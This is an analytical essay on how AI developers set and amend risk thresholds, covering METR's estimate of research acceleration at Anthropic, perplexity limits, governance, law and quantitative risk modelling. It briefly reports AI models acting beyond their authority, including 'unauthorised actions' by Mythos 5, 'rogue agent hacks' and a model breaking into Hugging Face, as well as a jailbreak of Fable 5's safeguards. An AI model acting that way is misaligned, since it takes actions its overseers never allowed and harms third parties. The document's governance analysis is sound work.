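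Anthropic has changed the threshold's wording twice since February 2026. Version 3.0 of the policy referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant progress in capabilities. In July, it excluded the case in which AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere. Anthropic acknowledges in its changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

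OpenAI set a much higher figure for the same danger. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level for self-improvement if it lets the company produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and the company sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI gives the example of cutting the time to four weeks, which implies that it took about 20 weeks in 2024. A company moving at three times its old pace would be well above Anthropic's figure but well below OpenAI's.

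OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator. The company could confirm that it had crossed the threshold only after three months at four weeks per generation, which is about three generations, or more than a year's progress at the 2024 pace. The framework therefore also has a leading indicator, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which has no number attached.

### How close to two?

At the start of 2026, Anthropic was already having trouble applying an easier threshold then in its policy, which was whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February the company found that Claude Opus 4.6 could not, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Much of that judgement came from the survey of 16 employees described earlier. METR objected to the small sample,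 the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them, and cited its own research showing that people answer such surveys unreliably. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could replace a researcher.

By August, Anthropic was estimating how much AI was accelerating research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR could read, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators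 implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR was right, because an estimate of 1.97 is 1.5% below the threshold, and nobody can measure the pace of research nearly that precisely. Anthropic's public statement accurately reported its central estimate but left out the uncertainty, which mattered more to anyone wondering whether the company had crossed its threshold.

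METR published its own assessment on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR did the work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held some fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

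The central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared the scores' growth since October 2025 with their growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Rate compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
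| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. The estimate was lower when METR included all developers. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its models' later improvement, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

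METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. This guess affects the threshold as much as the 1.9 does, because Anthropic compares the actual rate with what it would expect without AI's help. If 80% of the extra 0.9 comes from AI, the rate without it would be about 1.18 times the earlier one, and

1.9 ÷ 1.18 ≈ 1.6.

On that reading, progress has not doubled. But AI may already have been speeding up progress before October 2025. If so, the earlier period is too fast to be a fair baseline, and the true ratio is higher. The published figures could support either conclusion.

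It is unclear whether the unpublished figures would settle the question. Anthropic said it redacted "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Better tests may not help soon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published later in November, reported that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

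### A threshold met on expectation

In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued on 6 November that the company had already met it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence. METR itself said only that it was plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed the threshold.

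On 10 November Anthropic amended the filing and declared that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from its current models. The policy allows this because it says "observe or expect".

A good reason to count expectations is that a company that waits until it has measured a doubling over several generations of models will act too late, as OpenAI's lagging indicator shows. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as having found no bottleneck that would keep progress from speeding up further. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) But expectations are harder to check than observations. By relying on an expectation, Anthropic could accept the consequences of crossing the threshold without conceding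 that METR's reading of the July models might have been right.

Under the policy, a model that crosses this threshold is "highly capable", which mostly means it gets more scrutiny. If a Risk Report on such a model omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk, Anthropic must give at least one external reviewer a nearly complete version and ask for public comments within 30 days. Anthropic previously arranged reviews voluntarily. Its commitments to delay a model in certain competitive situations also apply only to highly capable models.

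It is unclear whether these duties have begun. The policy applies them to a model that crosses the threshold, but Anthropic's declaration is about its overall progress and models it has not yet built. Read strictly, the policy does not count any current model as highly capable, and the first mandatory review would come with a later one. A looser reading is that the whole company has crossed the threshold, so the next Risk Report needs a reviewer.

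Anthropic also plans stronger protections at this threshold, but it had started some of them long before. It had launched its experimental security projects by April. Another goal is to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. The strictest standard at this level, which remains a recommendation to the industry, would require a strong argument that even the chief executive could not misuse the models to cause a catastrophe.

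Under Anthropic's policy, outside scrutiny increases and some conditional promises take effect when the pace of progress doubles. The policy does not require Anthropic to slow down at that point, and it sets no second threshold at three or four times the old pace.

### Limiting perplexity

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a numerical limit that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in late November. Companies would each adopt "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

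Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

and perplexity = e^loss. Suppose that a model gave the right token probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 in a passage of three tokens. Its perplexity is 4, which means that on average it was as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity. Developers measure it after *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text.

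Pachocki published OpenAI's perplexity figures going back to GPT-3.5, although they show competitors where the company stands. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects the reactions, which were mostly grateful. One commentator argued that perplexity would be a much better basis for pacing than computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using the same computing power more efficiently. A limit on perplexity would capture that gain even if computing power stayed the same.

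Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit. First, it leaves out what models gain from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives the figures behind this objection and summarises the other two: developers can shift the loss by changing how they arrange the training or format the test, and a cap would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

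| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnet models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but their scores differ by more than 15 points. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than any other OpenAI model in the table but is less capable than o1 or o3. As Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's figures, pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. If the companies had agreed in 2023 on a limit a little below GPT-4's loss, it could have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed GPT-5.2, a far more capable model.

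A limit on loss might work better now. Pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3, with a large drop in loss by GPT-6.2 and another for OpenAI's next internal model, so a limit set today would probably restrict something. But the figures are somewhat doubtful. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may have distorted the comparison, and it admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of text. Each company also measures loss with its own code, so Anthropic and OpenAI can compare how steeply their loss curves fall but not the values on them. They therefore couldn't yet agree on a single limit for both companies.

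Even a perfectly comparable measure would not settle where to set the limits. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. A company that agreed to stop at a certain value would therefore not know whether its model was still far from a dangerous ability or had just acquired one. Pachocki's proposal partly addresses this problem by making the next step depend on progress in understanding and monitoring models, so companies would at least learn more at each stop.

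Kaplan would rather combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already reported figures on how much of its research AI performs, how well it oversees AI agents, and how it divides its computing power, but it set no limit on any of them. A combination would be harder to game than loss alone. But companies would have to agree on a limit for each measure, and for the acceleration of research they would face the same problem Anthropic faced in August, when its private estimate of that acceleration was just under two.

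## Who sets the limits and who can change them

In August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI was speeding up its research by slightly less than a factor of two. It compared this estimate with a threshold that it had written itself and had last reworded on 8 July. Other developers are in much the same position. Each writes its own thresholds, tests its own models, and decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and what happens next. The companies differ mainly in which of their people hold these powers and whether anyone else can object in time.

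### Who decides at Anthropic and OpenAI

At Anthropic, most of the power lies with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy. Under the current version of the policy, this officer proposes amendments, decides what the text means when it is unclear, approves releases based on the risk assessments, checks major contracts against the policy, and receives reports of violations.

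Staff experts draft each Risk Report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead, and tell the board afterwards. The board must approve the report only when marginal risk plays a major role in the decision.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust gets the same documents. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and they elect a majority of the board. On 29 April 2026 the company gave the Trust the power to demand an outside review of any Risk Report, and to approve or reject the reviewers. The reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people involved may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there.

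Those are good rules, but the review starts late. The chief executive and the officer have already approved the report when Anthropic sends it to reviewers, which it does within a week of sending it to the board. The report covers models that the public may have been using for months. Anthropic hopes reviewers will finish before the board sees the report, and may later require this. For now, trustees who thought the company was taking too much risk could publicise their view through a reviewer or, more drastically, change the board.

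Employees also act as a check on Anthropic, which must give at least 200 of them the full Risk Report. Until July, every employee with regular clearance received it, but Anthropic decided that the company had grown too large and some of the material had become too sensitive. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer must reach at least one board member. Roughly once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the outcomes were safe.

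OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has many duties but little independence. It judges thresholds and safeguards, approves the threat models used under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and decides in unclear cases whether the framework covers a model. The chief executive or a delegate appoints its members to one-year terms and picks its chair, who makes any final decisions for the group. The chief executive or delegate also has the final say, "including accepting any residual risks". The framework gives the group no power to "filibuster", so they can decide without waiting for it.

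| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Judges whether a model has crossed a threshold | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, on the advice of staff | Safety Advisory Group |
| Approves release | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or delegate |
| Can overrule them | Board and Trust, if marginal risk plays a major role | Board |
| Can call for outside opinion | The Trust, which can insist on it | Safety Advisory Group, if it chooses |
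| Changes the thresholds | Board, in consultation with the Trust, on a proposal from the chief executive and the officer | Chief executive or delegate, on the group's recommendation |

The most important difference is in who can change the limits. Anthropic's executives need the board's approval to change a threshold. OpenAI handles an amendment like any other decision, so the person who decides whether to release a model can also change the rule that would block the release, unless the board reverses the change. How much protection a board provides depends on its willingness to say no to the chief executive, and neither company has published an example of its board doing so over a release.

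Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published less about who decides. An early-2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework named several of the internal bodies involved, including an AGI Safety Council. Meta's February 2025 framework let a leadership team approve a model, ask for more tests or require further safeguards. xAI wrote in August 2025 that it intended to assign "risk owners" to particular dangers, but did not say who would approve a release. All three companies write and amend their own thresholds, and none of these frameworks gives an outsider the power to block a release.

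### Amendments close to the limit

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. A policy for a fast-moving technology has to change, and the company has always called its policy a living document. But several changes, at Anthropic and at other developers, came just as a model was approaching the limit being changed.

| Date | Change | What was close at the time |
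|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic excludes more kinds of insider from its ASL-3 security standard | It released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard, eight days later |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic drops its lower threshold for automated research and keeps a higher one | Two weeks earlier it had called the lower one increasingly difficult to rule out |
| 26 May 2026 | Anthropic rewrites its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | It put a Mythos-class model on general release in June |
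| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic narrows what counts as a doubling in the pace of AI progress | Its private estimate in August was just under two |
| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI announces a rewrite of its framework | It had said 11 days earlier that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra |

The February change shows why timing alone proves little, because it removed the lower threshold but kept much of what crossing it would have required. If a model had crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to identify the main risks from misaligned models and explain how it had dealt with them. Anthropic had already promised to report on this for all future frontier models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not they crossed the threshold, and the new policy requires every Risk Report to cover misalignment.

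SaferAI's audit recorded a similar case at xAI, which dropped its draft thresholds after Grok 4 had exceeded some of them.

Developers have a decent explanation for the pattern, which is that they often find out what a threshold means only when a model gets near it and somebody has to apply the wording to a test result. In April, for example, Anthropic removed an ambiguity from its research threshold, which was better than leaving it in.

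In the policy's first year, Anthropic completed one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. The next version, in October 2024, extended the deadline to six months. Anthropic argued that frequent testing had forced its teams to rush, and concluded from the first year that "we needed to incorporate more flexibility into our policies". The same revision ended the board's advance approval of the tests, because the best tests changed too often for that to be practical. Both changes may well have been right, but the company that found the rules too strict was also the one that had to follow them, and it didn't need any outsider's agreement to change them.

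Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for improving its safeguards, and promises to "strive to avoid" lowering a goal simply because it cannot reach it. It makes no such promise about its thresholds, but it could. It could also agree to keep a model already in training under the old thresholds when it changes them. At present, it has to publish a new version of its policy no later than the day it takes effect, so it could change a threshold and release a model under the new one on the same day.

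### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI's case differs from the others because its Preparedness Framework was incomplete from the start. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the April 2025 version did not yet specify how OpenAI would respond to Critical capabilities. Axios reported that most of that version dated back to 2023.

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said it needed a broader approach and would "evolve" the framework. The new version is supposed to connect the company's monitoring, alignment and security measures across training and deployment, and to better reflect future models and the environments they work in. OpenAI released Astra 16 days later under the old version. By early December it had not published the new text, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it will change the definition of Critical, keep the rule about halting development, or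 still give the chief executive the final decision.

Meanwhile, OpenAI has been working under stricter rules that are not in the framework. Code written by a model must run in stronger isolation, and OpenAI designed its network so that a single break-in should not be enough to reach the internet. When automated monitors detect what looks like a violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

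In one way this rule is better than anything in the framework, because it sets a deadline, puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, and lets the staff on duty decide. But it isn't part of the framework, so OpenAI can change it without following even the framework's modest amendment procedure.

OpenAI also misjudged which models to monitor. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. According to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. A framework that applies stricter rules to more dangerous models depends on someone estimating the danger correctly.

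A dispute about staff made the August announcement look worse. The Financial Times had reported that at the end of July OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Senior people in existing teams had taken over subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI called this streamlining before a stock-market listing, and nobody appeared to have lost a job, according to Constantin's summary of the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

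An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team and said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Constantin admitted that The Next Web, which ran the article, should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

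Both accounts describe separate leaders for separate dangers, and they differ mainly over whether this still amounts to a team. The practical worry is that no one may be looking at all the dangers together. OpenAI could answer that its head of safety and its Safety Advisory Group do. However, its Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026, lists a "Head of Preparedness" separately from the "Head of Safety Systems" among the people who may propose changes to the framework. OpenAI's reply to the article did not mention a head of preparedness.

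### Restraint that no threshold required

Some of the strongest restraint in 2026 had little to do with thresholds. In the spring, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic's policy did not require this, as it contains no threshold for cyberattacks. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75* reports that Anthropic also judged Mythos 5 too great a cyber risk to release publicly without safeguards. In June, Anthropic released a version with safeguards to the public as Fable 5. The Next Web pointed out that the release came four days before Anthropic filed for its stock-market listing.

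Anthropic paused again in the summer, halting the training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). The pause followed two incidents the company had reported in late July, one of which involved unauthorised actions by Mythos 5. OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning had a similar cause.

The November pause is more unusual because no incident prompted it. Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company would delay the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It would also withhold new frontier models from general release until its filters against misuse had improved, and wait 14 days before using each new one for research into more capable models.

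Supporters of company discretion can cite all of these cases. A threshold covers only dangers somebody foresaw, and the people at Anthropic acted on a danger their policy had left out. Amodei also claims that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

But a company that pauses voluntarily can also resume when it chooses. Anthropic has published no measure of how good its filters must become before general releases restart, so outsiders will not be able to check whether it met its own condition. Amodei does not favour a long stop. He considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Competitors, customers and shareholders will all have views on how long a voluntary pause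 should last, and a written threshold would at least give the company a standard to cite when answering them.

### What the law adds

Laws in Europe and America now require the largest developers to have risk limits. Williams and Freund note that several of these laws build on the companies' own frameworks, which helps explain why the laws leave so much to the companies.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes furthest. Signing it is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they meet the AI Act's binding duties. A company that signs must do the following for each serious risk it identifies:

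- define measurable tiers of risk, based at least on what the model can do
- explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and justify that approach
- leave a safety margin for what its tests may have missed
- go ahead with developing or releasing the model only if it finds both the individual risks and the overall risk acceptable

Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a developer that finds a risk unacceptable must act, for example by adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

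The code thus allows a company to proceed only if the risk is acceptable, but lets the company define "acceptable". The European Commission's AI Office can object that a company's criteria are inadequate. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and under the AI Act it can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. By using these powers case by case, the Commission could eventually establish something like a common limit, but it has not published a level of risk that every developer must stay below.

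OpenAI's treatment of persuasion shows the EU code's influence and its limits. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, saying that it did not fit the definition of severe harm and needed society-wide solutions. The code lists harmful manipulation among four risks that every signatory must assess, so OpenAI had to include it in the Frontier Governance Framework it wrote for regulators. That framework sets out three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where it calls OpenAI's approach "exploratory". OpenAI thinks monitoring after release will work better than testing beforehand. That may be true, but the code lets companies omit tiers only for risks other than the four it lists.

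The code also requires companies to revisit decisions after a release. OpenAI must reassess a risk, and update its report to the AI Office as appropriate, if it has reason to think that the basis for accepting the risk has been "materially undermined", for example by a serious incident or further training. It also considers every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating.

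California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it and review it every year. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer that expected to break its framework could avoid a fine by loosening the framework first, provided that it publicly explained why.

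It also matters which document the law applies to. OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework, not its Preparedness Framework, as the document California's law requires. The top tier for cyberattacks has almost the same wording in both, but the promise to halt development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards appears only in the Preparedness Framework. The Frontier Governance Framework forbids *deployment* while the remaining risk is above acceptable levels. Anthropic also addresses the law's requirements in a separate compliance framework and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

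Both companies therefore keep some of their most demanding promises in documents that the law does not directly require them to follow. The promises may still have some legal force, because California also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A company could violate that rule by announcing one policy and secretly following another, but probably not by openly changing its policy.

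New York came closer to setting its own standard. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Courts would have had to decide what was unreasonable, as they already do in negligence cases, and over the years their rulings might have set a limit that no company had chosen. The governor and the legislature dropped that ban in later amendments, which brought the law closer to California's. The amended act is due to take effect in January 2027. Like California's law, it requires developers to publish and follow their own frameworks, and it adds a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents.

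### When a government objects to a release

The US government has intervened more directly, but without publishing a standard. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release. The Center for AI Safety reports that the order divided testing of these models among several national security bodies, including the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA.

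Anthropic released Fable 5 the following week, and the government soon restricted it. Officials were concerned about a jailbreak, published on X on 10 June, that allegedly got around the model's safeguards. Anthropic examined the technique and found that it produced only "minor, previously known vulnerabilities". The Next Web reported that by 15 June the company had sent senior staff to Washington to negotiate with the Commerce Department.

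The government's argument was serious. As the Center for AI Safety put it, Anthropic had judged the unprotected model too dangerous to release, so Fable would pose much the same danger if people could easily remove the protection. Anthropic's answer was also reasonable, because a jailbreak that reveals only well-known flaws hasn't removed much protection. To settle the dispute, the two sides would have needed to agree on how much help a model may give an attacker before its release becomes unacceptable. Anthropic's policy set no such limit for cyberattacks, and the government had not published one.

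In this case a public authority overruled a developer's judgement that a risk was acceptable. But it objected to one model because of one jailbreak, so other developers could learn little from the decision about what would be allowed. No authority in the EU, California, New York or Washington has yet set an acceptable level of risk, as nuclear regulators have for reactors.

### Proposals to move the decision elsewhere

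The companies say they want governments to do more. Amodei proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a generally slower pace at the frontier. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) calls for common rules on transparency, public institutions strong enough to evaluate models before release, and a mix of agreements among laboratories and government measures to control the pace. It also warns against letting "perfect" become "the enemy of good" and promises more concrete proposals on pacing.

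Both would give outsiders more information and influence. Evaluators and auditors could tell a government how dangerous a model is, but they would still need to know how much danger is too much. At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies promised to define their thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate, but SaferAI found hardly any sign that they had done so.

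The general public has had even less influence. In 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, worked with OpenAI to ask roughly 1,000 Americans which AI risks mattered most to them. That year it also worked with Anthropic to have a similar number of people propose and vote on principles for a chatbot's behaviour. These projects showed that ordinary people will take part and can produce usable results. The organisers did not ask participants in either project how large a chance of catastrophe they would accept in return for the benefits of a more capable model.

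The public may not understand the technology well enough to estimate its risks, which is a good reason to leave the estimates to specialists. But knowing how a model works doesn't qualify anyone to decide how many deaths other people should risk. Ministers and judges without engineering degrees have helped to set limits for chemical plants and reactors. A government could have experts explain the likely benefits and the range of estimated risks to a randomly chosen panel of citizens, ask the panel for a limit, and open the proposed limit to public comment before making it binding.

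The harder problem is applying the answer. Suppose that such a panel accepted a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 that AI would help somebody carry out an attack killing 1,000 people. That limit covers all developers together. With five of them and equal shares, each could add at most

1/10,000 ÷ 5 = 1 in 50,000 a year.

If a sixth company starts up, either each company's share of the risk shrinks to 1 in 60,000 or the total rises above what the panel accepted. A regulator with authority over all six would have to settle this, since each company can amend only its own framework, but some of them might be in other countries.

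## Whether engineering methods can be applied to AI models

A developer that accepted a limit on the chance of an attack, such as 1 in 10,000 a year, could not directly test whether its model met that limit. Testers can count how often a model refuses a request, or watch whether it helps a novice through a laboratory task, but they cannot observe such a small chance. Engineers have the same difficulty with rare accidents, so they work backwards from the limit to something they can measure. Several researchers want AI developers to do the same.

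### Working backwards from a limit

Koessler and colleagues describe three steps. Somebody, ideally a regulator, sets the limit on risk. Analysts then build a *risk model*, which traces the path from an ability to harm and estimates how likely each step is. Finally, they look for the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and the company uses that level as its capability threshold. When Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024, companies mostly considered whether an ability could lead to disaster and paid little attention to how likely that was. This can make a threshold needlessly strict, for instance if the people who would misuse the ability cannot get access to the model.

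For now, Koessler and colleagues want the limit to inform decisions but not settle them. If the estimated risk exceeded the limit, a company might have to tell its board or a regulator, who could have a veto, or pay for another round of outside tests. A company could also keep a capability threshold that looked too lax if it had good reason to distrust the estimate, or if the capability brought large benefits. That exception is wide, because a company can nearly always find a reason to distrust an estimate. Even so, a company that named its limit beforehand would find it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable.

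Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter rule in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. They start with a risk tolerance, the level of risk a developer may not exceed, and turn it into two scores, one for how dangerous the model is and one for how well the safeguards work. If the model reaches its score before the safeguards reach theirs, development stops until the safeguards catch up. A developer that knows any two of the tolerance, the model's score and the safeguards' score can calculate the third. Campos and colleagues think developers have few effective safeguards against the worst dangers, so in practice developers would mostly have to limit what their models can do.

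Campos and colleagues would have regulators set the risk tolerance through a democratic process. Until then, they want each developer to publish its own tolerance after consulting the public. Developers could do most of the work before a model finishes training, so the method need not delay a release for long.

Limits on acceptable risk vary so much between industries and countries that copying one would not settle what the limit for AI should be. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. The right limit also depends on which dangers it covers. American regulators used to set a separate risk limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch (explosive debris, toxic gas and blast). They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for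 all three, which is about the same as the earlier limits combined. An AI regulator would likewise have to decide whether a limit applied to biological attacks alone or to every kind of attack.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. The limit for one model is an added chance of 1 in 10,000 a year of a mass-casualty attack. Each year 100 groups try to carry out such an attack, and without the model each has a one-in-a-million chance of success. The model raises that chance tenfold for any group that gets past its safeguards. If r is the share of groups that get past, the added risk each year is

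100 × r × (10 − 1) ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.0009 × r.

This stays within the limit if

r ≤ 0.0001 ÷ 0.0009 ≈ 11%.

So the developer may release the model if at most 11% of the groups can get past its safeguards. This limit is not especially strict, because the 100 groups already pose a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year without the model, and the rule lets a single model double that risk. If five developers had to share this allowed increase equally, each could release its model only if at most 2.2% of the groups could get past its safeguards.

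A model that raises the chance of success a hundredfold adds 0.0099 × r, and the permitted share falls to 1%. In Campos and colleagues' terms, the tolerance is 1 in 10,000, the model's score is the factor by which it raises the chance of success, and the safeguards' score is r.

The developer still has to turn r into something a red team can test, since a group can try again after a refusal. If every group makes 50 independent attempts, and at most 11% of groups may succeed at least once, the chance of success per attempt can be no higher than

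1 − 0.889^(1/50) ≈ 0.24%.

For the hundredfold model, the safeguards can let through no more than 0.02% of attempts. Safeguards that let through 0.085%, the figure calculated earlier from Astra's refusal rate, would be good enough for the first model but not for this one. The developer could work out these limits before running any tests, and so would know in advance which results would stop the release.

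Attempts are not really independent, and a developer would need evidence about how persistent attackers are, but the calculation at least shows which evidence is missing.

### Estimates for real attacks

The most detailed attempt to fill in such numbers comes from SaferAI, the group that audited the companies' frameworks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from an amateur's phishing emails to espionage by a leading state. For each, they estimated the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. To get the chance of success, they broke the attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics, and multiplied the chances of completing each step.

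One scenario concerns ransomware gangs that attack small and medium-sized companies. Without AI, Murray and colleagues estimated

10 gangs × 200 attacks × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

They took these inputs from police cases, surveys and security companies' reports, and checked them against one another. For example, the estimate implied that each gang member would earn about $150,000 a year, which seemed plausible.

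Murray and colleagues then had to estimate how much AI would change each number. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The experts looked at tasks from two hacking benchmarks and estimated what attackers could do with an AI that could solve each task. They gave a best guess and a range for every answer, discussed their reasons, and then estimated again. Each expert had to make 50 estimates for this one scenario. Repeating this for the other eight scenarios would have been too slow, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts for those. Finally, a computer drew many random combinations of the answers to get a range for the total damage.

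In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of October 2025 increased the expected damage, but the ranges were very wide. In the ransomware scenario, the imaginary experts' answers put the damage with AI between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion a year, a factor of about 200. The most likely value was $103 million, almost the same as the estimate without AI. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Murray and colleagues calculated the estimate without AI by multiplying best guesses, but the uncertainty is plainly much larger than the effect they wanted to measure.

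The human experts expected a much larger increase in damage than the imaginary experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The two groups mostly agreed about the chance that each step would succeed, but disagreed about quantities such as the number of attackers. Some results also seem to come from the method itself. In the espionage scenario, AI seemed to reduce the damage, partly because the imaginary experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which removed the most expensive cases and lowered the average.

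Murray and colleagues rightly advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They also left out safeguards, on the grounds that determined attackers could get past them. In the worked example, leaving out safeguards means setting r at 100%, which gives an added risk of 9 in 10,000, nine times the limit. For a release decision, r is the most important term because the developer can do more to change it than any other.

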